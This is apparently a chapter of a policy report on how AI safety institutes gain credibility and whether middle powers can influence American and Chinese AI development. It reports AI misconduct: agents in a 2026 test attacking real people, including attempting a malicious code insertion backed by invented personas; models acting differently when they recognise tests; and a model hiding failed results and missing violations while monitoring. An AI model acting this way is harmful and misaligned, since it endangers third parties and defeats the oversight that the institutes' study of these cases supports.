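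Countries without strong legal powers might do better to supply evidence to a regulator that has them. Iradukunda suggests that a country keep a database of serious AI incidents, organised by the harm categories in the EU's code, and share it with the AI Office. The AI Office could then question the developer or require a fix, so a Kenyan finding could affect a developer even without a Kenyan law. Iradukunda warns, however, that the better-resourced partner in such arrangements sets the agenda and the methods.

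### What evidence would settle the question?

Most of the documented changes to models so far came from expertise, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both described fixes that followed British and American tests. But the companies were willing to make these changes. Legal powers exist for changes they would refuse, so comparing numbers of fixes would be unfair to the AI Office.

Testers could check for a Brussels effect, in which EU rules change products elsewhere, by putting the same questions to a model from inside and outside the EU. If the safeguards differed, the law's effect would have stopped at the border. If they were the same, researchers would still need to know whether the developer had added them because of the EU's code of practice. It would help to know when the safeguards were added and to compare them with those of Meta, which declined to sign the code, although Meta is only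 one company and must still obey the Act. California began to regulate frontier developers at about the same time as the EU, which makes it harder to attribute safeguards to either law.

The most useful evidence about the British institute would be a full list of the flaws it reported, what each developer did about them, and which requests for access developers refused. Published accounts mostly cover the successes.

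The most informative cases would be those where making the change is expensive for the developer. If a developer delayed a launch or retrained a model on an institute's advice, with no law requiring it, that would be strong evidence that expertise brings influence. If a developer resisted the same advice but then obeyed an order from the AI Office and applied the change worldwide, that would be equally strong evidence for legal powers. Anthropic's decision to restructure its safeguards after government testers found a severe jailbreak comes closest to the first case, because a patch would probably have been cheaper. The AI Office has not yet publicly ordered a change that a developer resisted.

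## How do safety institutes gain and lose credibility?

An institute that cannot order a developer to fix a model has to persuade it, which works only if people believe the institute's findings. Credibility here means outsiders' justified belief that an institute is competent, independent and candid. A competent institute measures what it intends to measure and does no damage in the process. An independent one would report the same result even if it annoyed a company or a minister. A candid one makes clear what it found, how sure it is and what it got wrong. The belief has to be justified because outsiders can also trust an institute that hasn't earned it, at least until someone checks its work.

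Outsiders may judge an institute differently because they see different parts of its work. A developer whose engineers meet the testers every week can assess their skill directly, but also wants them to keep its secrets. Researchers want the institute to disclose its methods, because they can't check its results otherwise. Another government may care most about whether the institute will share what it learns, and whether anyone can stop it. Most of the public sees only headlines. An institute that withholds a report at a developer's request may gain credibility with the developer but lose it with everyone else.

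### Independence

The UK institute has to ask developers for access to the models it tests. If a harsh report could lead a developer to withhold its next model, the institute has a reason to soften its reports, and outsiders can't tell which findings it left out.

Events in autumn 2026 came close to testing this worry. On 4 August the institute disclosed that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had acted against real people during an evaluation. Four weeks later Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without first giving the institute access. Anthropic gave no reason. It may have been punishing the institute, but there are other possible explanations. The institute had paused its riskiest cyber tests, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The US government also wanted to test new models before foreign testers did. In late September Kelly, citing Politico,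 reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their latest models from the British until American agencies had reviewed them. A senior US official called this "our policy with every new frontier model". The White House wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

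Access resumed after 17 days, according to *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) relayed a Telegraph report that the Trump administration had dropped its request. On 23 October, within a fortnight of that report, the institute published a second critical study of Mythos 5, which it would have been unlikely to do if it were keeping quiet in exchange for access.

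The American hold did more damage to the institute's claim to be independent of governments. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the institute could act as an "honest broker" on technical questions, partly because it belongs to neither AI superpower. Beijing has less reason to accept this now that Washington has shown it can interrupt the institute's access to models. They also want the institute to help British testing firms win contracts, which they concede would need a political decision to widen its mandate. That would make it harder for the institute to act as an honest broker, because a foreign developer with a bad result could suspect it of trying to generate business for British firms.

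Testers also need some privacy from the companies they test. A developer that can read every question the testers put to its model learns what they are looking for and could prepare the next model to pass. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outsiders can't fully trust an evaluation if the evaluators lack privacy, although position papers on outside access usually focus on protecting the developer's secrets.

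Financial interests create a more familiar conflict. Ian Hogarth, the institute's first chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined. "I've got a mortgage, so it wasn't a trivial decision at all," he told The New York Times. If Anthropic reached the valuation that the newspaper thought possible in May 2026, a stake worth £100,000 at the start of 2023 would have grown to over £20 million, before dilution from new shares. Nobody could expect the public to trust a chair with that much money in one company. Because he gave up so much potential profit, the sale was more convincing than a promise to be impartial. But it could not remove his ties to the company's founders or change the opinions that led him to invest, and selling before he took the post would have been better.

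Staff moves between AI companies and the institute are a harder problem. The institute's testers are good partly because some of them used to work at OpenAI and Google. Those who see the job as a "tour of duty" will eventually leave, and AI companies are the obvious employers. A tester who hopes to join a developer may hesitate to embarrass it. The institute could require a waiting period before staff join a company whose models they have tested, but that would put off some people, who already give up most of what they could earn. The problem is worse at Japan's institute, because its part-time staff work for industry and the institute at the same time.

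### From "Safety" to "Security"

Outsiders also judge an institute's independence by who can change its purpose, and why. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the British institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Thian's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* quotes a government statement that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" and would instead concentrate on the most serious risks. A new team would study criminal uses of AI, such as making images of child sexual abuse, and the institute would work with the Home Office and the defence ministry's science laboratory.

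There is a good case for the change. The institute had at most about a hundred technical staff and could not study everything. Courts and regulators can examine a biased hiring tool after its release, but someone has to discover a model's skill with pathogens beforehand. Kyle argued that the new focus would raise public confidence in AI and so help the economy. Much of the institute's work stayed the same, and some of it goes beyond security in the narrow sense. The New York Times reports that the institute published a study in 2025 showing that chatbots can sway people's political opinions, and that it examines whether models behave differently when they notice a test.

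Critics thought the institute had abandoned people AI already harms. Thian quotes the technology site The Register, which summed up the new policy as "Enjoy your biased, racist AI", so long as nobody used it for terrorism or sex crimes. Others complained on the institute's LinkedIn page that safety also covers transparency, bias and data security.

The timing of the change is a stronger objection than the choice of subjects. Ministers announced it within days of Vance's attack on AI safety and Britain's refusal to sign the Paris statement. At about the same time, the government signed an agreement with Anthropic to explore using the company's AI in public services. This does not prove that Washington or Anthropic influenced the institute's remit. But after seeing ministers remove one subject, observers can reasonably wonder which they will remove next, and how much evidence will influence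 that decision.

The US testing centre has been even less stable. By October 2026, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) referred to a "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence", apparently the US centre's third name in under three years.

Changing an institute's name affects its credibility less than changing what it tests and publishes. The British institute therefore probably lost credibility with people who study discrimination, but little with developers, who kept giving it unreleased models for another eighteen months.

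### The July 2026 incident

The institute's competence came into question when AI agents in one of its own tests acted outside the simulation. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine evaluation of seven models on two simulated networks. To find out the most the models could do, the testers gave them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. Between 25 and 28 July, in 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. The institute found no real-world harm.

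| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The institute gives a total of ten runs and attributes one to GPT-5.6 Sol. The other nine are from Mythos 5 and make up about a fifth of that model's runs. With so few runs, a standard 95% confidence interval would range from about 11% to 35%. Even that range is too narrow, because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

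The institute handled the test well in some ways and badly in others. Its security team noticed unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July, and staff shut down every run within an hour. No agent tried to attack the institute's own systems. But the behaviour had begun three days earlier, and the monitoring that detected it was not designed to watch an evaluation in progress. The institute had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. It had also set up some tasks incorrectly, so they appeared impossible to complete within the rules. This doesn't fully explain the behaviour, since agents sometimes did the same thing with correct instructions.

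The institute did better on candour. It published its account a week after the discovery, admitted these mistakes, and planned an independent review by METR. METR uses the institute's software, so it isn't completely independent, but it has a reputation to protect. The account is less convincing where the institute calls itself "a capable organisation with strong safety practices" and says it exists to uncover this kind of behaviour. The testers had set out to compare two practice networks, and discovered the behaviour only because it set off a security alert.

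Not everyone was reassured. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that the institute had "accidentally attacked other companies", and he began his comment with "It happened again" because OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed incidents of their own. The Record reported that the series of incidents had raised questions about liability, disclosure and containment. Liability is especially awkward here because, if the malicious code had got through, its victims could have blamed either the company that built the model or the public body that had switched off its filters. Anthropic first responded by calling for a "broader conversation" about how to evaluate AI agents safely (Axios, *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026), which drew attention to the testing as well as to its model.

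The institute then spent two months on repairs. It restricted internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs tests, with support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. By 1 October it could resume most evaluations.

Its investigation of the model followed on 23 October. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the evaluation in simulation and ran it again. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* gives an example from the original incident, in which the agent noted that the software platform was probably real but still treated the developers who used it as part of the exercise. In the simulations, the model also frequently attacked in situations where, if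 asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar problems, though less prominently.

Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions that the situation is simulated. Otherwise, developers could dismiss an alarming result on the grounds that the model had recognised the test. Evaluators also can't assume that good behaviour in a test would continue outside it. AISI (2026) reported that newer Claude models attacked less often in its replays, but that their outputs more often mentioned being tested. The drop in attacks may reflect better behaviour or just a better ability to recognise tests.

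*Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic, after its own analysis, judged the behaviour severe. That judgement carries considerable weight because Anthropic had an interest in blaming the test, just as the institute had an interest in blaming the model. At least one developer, OpenAI, also kept its confidence in the testers and let them examine GPT-6 Astra before its release in late August, about three weeks after the disclosure.

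### Why access is not evidence

Governments often cite early access to a model as proof that their institute matters. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) appeared after leading AI companies had committed to letting outside evaluators examine their operations, but its title applies more widely. When an institute announces that it tested a model before release, the public learns only that it had a chance to find problems. The testers may have had too little time or asked the wrong questions. Their software may have misread the answers, as it did in the Network's first joint exercise. They may also have found a serious flaw and agreed not to disclose it. Outsiders cannot distinguish any of these cases from a thorough test of a safe model.

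Readers of an evaluation need to know how the institute tested the model and how far they can rely on the result. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada advises evaluators to explain the purpose of a test, the method, the exact version and settings of the model, the uncertainty in the results, and their own relationship with the developer. It illustrates uncertainty with a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. If the evaluators repeated the test with similar questions, they could expect a score between 74% and 89%. A rival that scored 87 might therefore be no better, and a minister who saw only the two scores could choose the wrong product.

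The most serious findings are often the hardest to check. The security researcher Thorsten Holz made this point in *Who checks what AI can do?*, published in Science after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their research models had compromised other organisations' systems. He gave the companies credit for reporting the incidents, but noted that nobody outside could have discovered or verified them. To search for further cases, Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts of its models' work that an automated scan had flagged, and found nothing else as severe. That search was much larger than most institutes could manage, but the company's own model did the reviewing, and an outsider without the transcripts can't repeat it.

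Access still matters, because testers with shallow access may have nothing worth publishing. Apollo Research (2026) argues that a deceptive model could recognise a test and appear harmless, so evaluators need deeper access, including to the model's inner workings. Apollo evaluates models and would benefit from deeper access, but the July investigation supports its concern.

Manheim points out in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* that policymakers who reject imperfect evaluations often end up with no evidence at all. When waiting would be dangerous and a precaution is inexpensive, a government can reasonably act on a test that nobody has repeated, for instance by asking hospitals to strengthen their computer systems. It should have more evidence before it bans a model or assures the public that one is safe. Manheim still wants readers to know what the evaluators did and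 how.

### How much the institutes publish

No institute can publish everything, because some material could be misused and because publishing all of a test's questions can spoil it. Developers may train later models on those questions, deliberately or by accident. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada therefore suggests different levels of disclosure. The public would get the purpose, a general description of the method and the limits of the results. Trusted governments would get more, and the developer would get the details it needs to fix a flaw. Evaluators would also keep some questions secret so that they could later check whether a model had merely learned the published ones.

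The British institute publishes more about individual models than the Network does. It named Claude Mythos in its April evaluation and explained what the tests could not show, and it named both models in its account of the July incident. But it keeps much of its other research private, and even if it published all its reports, they would not cover the tests that developers refused.

In the Network's joint exercises, the institutes have been more open about their methods and mistakes than about which models did badly. Japan's and Canada's institutes are better known for guides and advice, which carry little risk because they don't embarrass developers.

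To judge an institute's candour, it is more useful to look for published results that a powerful company or the institute's own government would have preferred to keep private than to count its publications. The British institute has published several such results. Germany's is only a few months old and has hardly had the chance.

### What the cases favour

Hogarth's share sale and the July disclosure did more for the British institute's credibility than any assurance could have, because both involved sacrifice and outsiders could see them. Other institutes could go further by requiring leaders to sell shares before they start, publishing a register of interests, and keeping testers away from the models of a recent or likely employer. The last rule would be difficult for a small institute, which may have only two or three people who understand a given kind of test.

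The July incident is also a reason to report failures in stages. The institute published the basic facts within a week, while it was still unsure what the agents had understood, and then took almost three months to study the causes. If it had waited for a full explanation, it would have looked as if it were hiding something, and other testers would have kept using the same risky settings. Early accounts will contain mistakes, so the institute has to correct them openly.

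Safer tests can be less informative. Cutting an agent off from the internet prevents it from attacking strangers, but also denies it tools that a real attacker would have, so the test may understate the danger. The British institute now requires its staff to justify internet access each time and watches agents as they work. This is a sensible compromise, but it makes testing slower and more expensive, and poorer institutes may have to give up the riskiest tests.

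A fixed remit would protect an institute from shifts in political priorities but could leave it studying outdated risks. Ministers could remain free to change the remit but explain in writing why they are changing it and who will take over any work the institute drops. Britain's 2025 announcement would have caused less suspicion with such an explanation.

Cooperation with developers involves the most difficult trade-off. In October 2026 the British institute, AISI, set out plans to work with them on technical best practice, and stressed that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements". The companies know things about their systems that no outsider does, so their help should improve the advice. But the institute may later have to judge whether the same companies follow it. Outsiders will find that judgement easier to believe if the institute has published the companies' comments on its drafts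 and explained which ones it rejected.

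## Can middle powers change what the United States and China do?

A country can run a competent, independent and candid institute and still have little effect on how American and Chinese companies develop AI. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Anton Leicht argues that people in middle powers should stop trying to steer that development. Leicht takes the dangers of AI seriously, and he co-wrote *The Race Worth Winning* and a 2025 call for a German institute. But he thinks safety advocates outside the two great powers have misjudged what their countries can do about those dangers.

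### Leicht's argument

Leicht thinks most of the AI safety movement reasons from one assumption. The worst risks arise when companies develop frontier models, so safety work in a middle power must aim to affect development in the United States and China. The movement has therefore campaigned for laws in the EU and Britain, lobbied governments to press Washington and Beijing, and sought signatures for a treaty. His case against this approach runs as follows:

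1. Foreign laws and treaties cannot bind American developers once compliance becomes a real burden, because the US government will protect them.
2. Quiet influence through mid-level officials worked while few politicians cared about AI, and now they care a great deal.
3. Open attempts to constrain the United States make safety advocates less credible, both there and in their own countries.
4. The movement has few people and limited goodwill, and what it spends on steering development it cannot spend elsewhere.
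5. Advocates in middle powers should therefore help their own countries cope with AI that others build.

He suggests plenty of work of that kind. Criminals and terrorists may use AI against rich countries whose governments have not prepared. If AI replaces workers in a middle power, the income may go to American companies that its government cannot tax, leaving less money to support those workers. And if AI spreads unevenly, some governments may start wars because they think they have a temporary advantage.

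That advice could be good even if middle powers have more influence than Leicht believes. But his premises directly challenge the hope that testing, summits and laws will affect what happens in San Francisco or Beijing.

### Can foreign rules bind American developers?

Leicht's main example is the EU's AI Act. He grants that the safety chapter of the code of practice implements the Act's rules for general-purpose models well. But he expects that when a rule becomes expensive, a developer will ask the US administration for help, and European governments will not insist on the rule because they fear American retaliation. He also doubts that the Act reveals much more about developers than SB-53, California's law on frontier AI.

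So far the EU has made two American developers answer formal questions, which is a small burden. The investigations the European Commission is preparing may be the first real test of Leicht's prediction. His comparison with California is less convincing, because Congress could override a state law, which would make the European duties matter much more.

Developers may also want some rules. AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that the heads of major AI companies asked the United Nations on 23 September to regulate the technology. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the UN that poorly managed AI could be a risk to humanity. This only slightly weakens the assumption that companies will always turn to Washington for help against regulation, because a chief executive can sincerely ask for regulation in general and still fight a particular rule that delays a product.

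Leicht credits a paper by Conjecture, a London AI company, and ControlAI, a campaign group, with being honest about what it would take to bind the United States. Under the plan, by his account, middle powers would threaten to sabotage the critical digital infrastructure of a former ally. He thinks the plan is on the right scale for its aim but has no chance of success, because countries could not back out halfway, each would gain a great deal by defecting, and governments with such different politics would never agree to it. He adds that Americans would reasonably take offence if the idea merely became well known.

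Someone who expects uncontrolled AI to kill everyone could reply that sabotage is the smaller risk. But many governments would have to hold that belief at the same time and keep it under American pressure. Threatening sabotage would also end the cooperation that gives middle powers their current access to American models. A country could hardly pursue this kind of coercion and soft power together.

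Chip suppliers have a less extreme form of leverage, which Leicht concedes is real. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make most of the world's memory chips. Leicht calls using this leverage "economically suicidal" but fears that desperate governments might do it anyway. ASML also depends on American parts, which helps Washington control where the company sells its machines.

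Suppliers could use their position more constructively if the United States and China ever agreed to limit the training of AI models. Inspectors would need to know where advanced chips were and what they were being used for, and the companies that make the chips could help build in the necessary checks. That would give the Netherlands or South Korea a part in carrying out an agreement, but not the power to make the two countries reach one.

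Independent evaluators avoid Leicht's objection in another way, because they do not try to bind anyone. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily changed their safeguards after British and American testers found flaws. These changes are real but narrower than the influence Leicht has in mind, since no British finding is known to have made a company stop or slow the development of a frontier model. The evidence suggests that a middle power can much more easily affect how well a developer protects a finished model than whether it builds the next one.

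### Has AI become too prominent for quiet influence?

Leicht thinks laws that use a large consumer market to influence foreign companies work best the first time. The EU's data protection law may have succeeded because officials settled it at a technical level and companies built their systems around it before political opposition grew. Each later law meets resistance sooner. Presidents and voters now see AI as too important to leave to specialists, and the US government watches for foreign rules that affect its technology companies. Leicht does not expect a Democratic administration to be much more welcoming of such rules.

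In September 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models from the UK institute, which fits this account. The institute had tested American models for almost three years under agreements that attracted little political attention until the models became important enough for the White House to care who saw them first.

But the administration soon dropped its request. If British officials persuaded it, this would be the best example so far of a middle power changing an American decision. American agencies may equally have finished their own tests and had no further reason to object. Crediting British diplomacy would require evidence of what the two governments said to each other.

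Some low-profile work also continues, such as the guidance that the institutes' Network completed in July 2026. But technical cooperation seems to survive where the United States helps write the text and has little to lose from it.

Prominence can also help middle powers by drawing in people who can pass laws. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* describes how the leader of the Liberal Democrats questioned Andy Burnham in the Commons about Anthropic's decision to withhold a model from the institute. The exchange followed a warning by Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, that AI had a more than 10% chance of wiping out humanity within ten years. Australia went further and announced a regulator after an OpenAI agent broke into a government website. Leicht is probably right that the period of unnoticed influence is over, but that does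 not mean more political attention always favours the developers.

### Does trying cost credibility at home?

According to Leicht, American safety advocates now have to defend themselves against the charge of wanting to import European rules. Leaders in middle powers increasingly regard past attempts to export their values through legislation as a damaging mistake. They have limited leverage over Washington and don't want to use it for a cause that benefits the whole world. Leicht also complains that safety advocates have been reluctant to support European data centres and frontier models because these might add another competitor to the AI race. That reluctance gives ministers who want a domestic industry reason to distrust the advocates' advice.

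His criticism of the advocates' position on European industry is fair. His wider claim, that rules for frontier AI look like a sacrifice of the national interest, fits recent British politics less well. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which has Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members, makes the economic case for such rules. The committee argues that Britain will benefit from AI only if people throughout the economy use it, which they won't do if they distrust it. It lists ten gaps in British law, which has no statutory power to get access to models, no independent checks on developers' safety claims, no mandatory incident reporting and no power to stop a dangerous system, among other omissions.

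Cyber-attacks have made it more obvious that better safeguards on American models are in other countries' national interest. In evidence to a parliamentary committee on 30 November 2026, the prime minister said Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined. The committee's chair published the evidence in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

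Testing also supports the programme that Leicht prefers. To protect hospitals and banks from AI misuse, a government needs to know what new models can do, preferably before criminals have them. Germany founded its institute largely for this reason. Leicht's point about scarce people and money therefore applies much more to small charities that must choose between lobbying for a treaty and advising on cyber defence than to an institute whose tests serve both purposes.

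### The June 2026 export controls

Dependence on American models extends well beyond the testers. Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026 and had withdrawn both by the end of that week. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reports that the Trump administration had directed the company to prevent foreign nationals from using them. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) says the Commerce Department gave the order after officials reportedly found ways to get round the models' safeguards.

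The reported wording did not distinguish allies from rivals, so British and Japanese customers counted as foreign nationals just as Chinese customers did. Anthropic took the models offline for everyone. It may have had little choice, because it could not easily verify each user's citizenship. American customers lost access too, but they could complain to a government they elect.

The restrictions lasted less than three weeks. The Commerce Department lifted them on 30 June after reviewing its national security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The US government evidently had its own reasons not to keep a leading American product off the market for long.

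It is less clear what happened to foreign testers. Read literally, a ban on use by foreign nationals would have covered British officials, including any who worked in the institute's San Francisco office. It is not known whether the US government privately exempted them. The interruption was short in any case, since the institute was running Mythos 5 in its own tests by 25 July.

The episode does establish that the United States made the decision. The reports say an American department raised the concern, imposed the ban and reviewed it, and allied governments had to accept the result. The alleged problem was a weakness in a model's safeguards, which is the kind of flaw that the British institute is good at finding. With its years of relevant experience, Britain might have expected to be consulted.

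Middle powers could reduce this dependence by keeping open-weight models as a reserve, since nobody can recall a model that users have already downloaded. These models are somewhat less capable, and many of the best are Chinese, which raises different security concerns. A domestic frontier model would be safer from foreign government orders but would cost far more than any safety institute.

### The US–China talks

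Tran's theory that middle powers can gain influence as trusted go-betweens depends on how the United States and China deal with each other. In the autumn of 2026 the two countries talked directly. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and that China's account called for AI to remain "always under human control".

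No middle power took part in either round. A direct channel reduces the value of anyone who carries messages between the two sides.

The talks have not made outside verification unnecessary, because two governments can exchange warnings on their own and still not believe each other's account of what happened in a laboratory. But governments need a verifier only once they have made a commitment to verify. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in the written statements after the meeting, so inspectors would have no published terms to check.

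Similar wording is weak evidence that middle powers influenced how the United States and China talk about AI. In September a group of middle-power leaders called for AI to stay under human control, and two months later China used similar words in Shenzhen. But Joe Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Middle powers also borrowed some language from the United States, as when Burnham told Parliament that the world needed "guardrails, to use President Trump's phrase".

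The talks therefore support Leicht's view of who takes part, but they still give middle powers something to prepare for. If the United States and China moved from general guardrails to a specific limit, they would need agreed definitions, tests and ways to report incidents. The institutes have worked on such questions for three years, though the two governments could still choose to use only American and Chinese experts.

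### Would acting together help?

At Davos in January 2026, Mark Carney described a rupture in the international order and warned that a country negotiating alone with a great power does so from weakness. He argued that middle powers should act together rather than compete with one another for favour. On AI, he wanted like-minded democracies to cooperate so that they would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers", meaning dominant states and the giant companies that run data centres.

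By September some leaders were trying this. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) reports that Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, texted Carney about a joint plan and got a reply within ten minutes: "Of course. We're in." Carney also discussed AI rules with Emmanuel Macron on the French islands of St Pierre and Miquelon, off Newfoundland. He proposed a "technology stability" body to help set norms and constraints.

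That name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. The board cannot bind governments, but it coordinates financial rules that national regulators then apply. This gives some support to the idea that voluntary standards can work. However, the board includes the United States and China, and few banks would care about its standards if it did not.

On 21 September Støre and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, published a joint statement, which the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reproduces. Leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries signed the first version, as did the president of the European Commission. They asked for three things:

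- Companies should develop safety protocols that include mandatory testing before deployment, and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents, and countries in every region should have access to trusted evaluation.
- UN members should explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI crosses a capability threshold.

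The statement puts independent testing, which began as a British practice, on the agenda of governments from Kazakhstan to South Africa. It does not specify who would make the testing mandatory. Most signatories had no law that could require it, and a company can drop any commitment it makes voluntarily.

Neither the United States nor China signed. Five of the Network's ten members did (Australia, Canada, the EU, Kenya and Singapore). Britain, France, Japan and South Korea were not on the first list, so the coalition lacked the government with the most experienced testers and two of the main suppliers of chips and chipmaking equipment. Leaders could still add their names later.

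In October, Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argued that other middle powers increasingly saw the need to cooperate and that Britain should help them. This fits Liz Kendall's earlier plan to pool efforts on AI security. A coalition could share the cost of testing, and a developer would find it harder to refuse many governments than one.

#### Free-riding

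A country may prefer to let others risk confronting Washington, because it will benefit from safer models whether or not it helped. Suppose, using invented figures, that ten countries consider refusing to buy any frontier model that independent testers have not examined. Each country that joins loses €2 billion in business and raises the chance that developers give in by 5 percentage points. Success is worth €10 billion to every country, including those that stayed out. By joining, a country would therefore lose €2 billion to raise its own expected benefit by only €0.5 billion.

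A country that joins pays €2 billion but adds only €0.5 billion to its own expected benefit (5% of €10 billion), so it stays out. If all ten joined, the chance of success would be 50%, and each would pay €2 billion for an expected benefit of €5 billion, a net gain of €3 billion. But a country that stayed out while the other nine joined would do better still, with an expected benefit of €4.5 billion at no cost.

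Members of a coalition can make joining more attractive by keeping some benefits for themselves, such as sharing test results or early warnings only with governments that joined. Washington can make leaving more attractive by offering one member early access to a model or a better supply of chips if it leaves. Leicht makes this point about the sabotage plan, but a much milder coalition would face the same problem.

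#### Divergent interests

Middle powers also want different things from AI. South Korea hopes to become one of the top three producers. France has Mistral to protect, and a strict rule on pre-release testing would burden a smaller developer more than OpenAI. Kenya's government has more use for affordable access and tests in local languages. The September statement is worded to accommodate these differences, calling for stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI". That aim is reasonable, but it does not settle what to do when a precaution delays access.

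Leaders can agree on human control of AI more easily than on who should have that control. The signatories include the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan as well as Norway and Finland. A government that censors its press may welcome an AI system that obeys the state, while its partners worry about such a system.

#### Pax Silica

The United States offers its partners a different coalition, Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure the supply of what AI needs, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Britain were among the first to join. Members hope for investment and a dependable place in American supply chains, which are more tangible rewards than a joint statement offers.

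A country can belong to Pax Silica and also support independent testing, as Australia and Singapore do. Membership would become a problem if a group of middle powers wanted to use chips to extract a concession from Washington, because South Korea and Japan would have to disrupt the supply chains they had promised to help secure. Pax Silica does not forbid members to criticise American AI policy, but membership gives them more to lose if they do.

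Coalitions look most promising for work that requires little of members and that each would want to do anyway, such as shared incident reports or joint tests, and least promising as a way to threaten a great power. Støre told The Wall Street Journal that he heard the American president saying, "The only thing that matters is beating China in the competition". A joint appeal from twenty governments is unlikely to outweigh that aim by itself.

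### Does coordination have to wait for a crisis?

In March 2026, Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* argued that rapid progress towards global rules might become politically possible only in a crisis, when the consequences of doing nothing became too serious to ignore, and recommended ways to prepare in advance. On this view, middle powers do useful work when they write tests and draft agreements that nobody will adopt yet, because governments alarmed by a crisis will turn to whatever already exists.

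Safety advocates made a version of this argument when they defended a call at the United Nations for "red lines" on AI. They said the call would give politicians something to turn to once they took the danger seriously. Leicht doubts that any US government would then let other countries dictate its actions, because AI is too valuable strategically and defiance would be popular at home.

The events of 2026 partly support both sides. After AI agents escaped from tests and attacked real systems, Australia planned a regulator, leaders signed the September statement, and the United States and China set up an incident channel. All of this happened within about five months, which is fast for diplomacy. But national governments acted mostly alone or in pairs, and no global agreement followed.

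An alarm can also push a great power to act alone. In June, when American officials thought Anthropic's new models were unsafe, they shut out foreigners before consulting anyone in public. A larger crisis might produce a stricter order instead of a treaty. Preparation would then help middle powers only if their plans covered a situation in which Washington had a reason to share control, such as an attack that American agencies could not trace or stop without foreign help.

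### The Manchester Compact

Britain is now trying to get an agreement before any such disaster. It takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies both rich and developing, for 2027, and Burnham wants members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. He announced the plan to a parliamentary committee on 30 November 2026, a day after the directors of the UK institute wrote to him.

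The letter warned that AI could take over more of the work of building AI while people became less able to monitor it. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes several of the letter's findings. OpenAI valued the use of its research agents in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The companies produced these figures themselves, which is a reason to let outsiders check them.

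In its own tests, the institute found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hid failed results from reviewers. When the model reviewed transcripts for known safety violations, it missed them in 19% of cases, and in 51% when it could also see the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before answering. In 85% of runs, the model suspected it was being tested. These results are worrying if developers plan to use AI to supervise AI.

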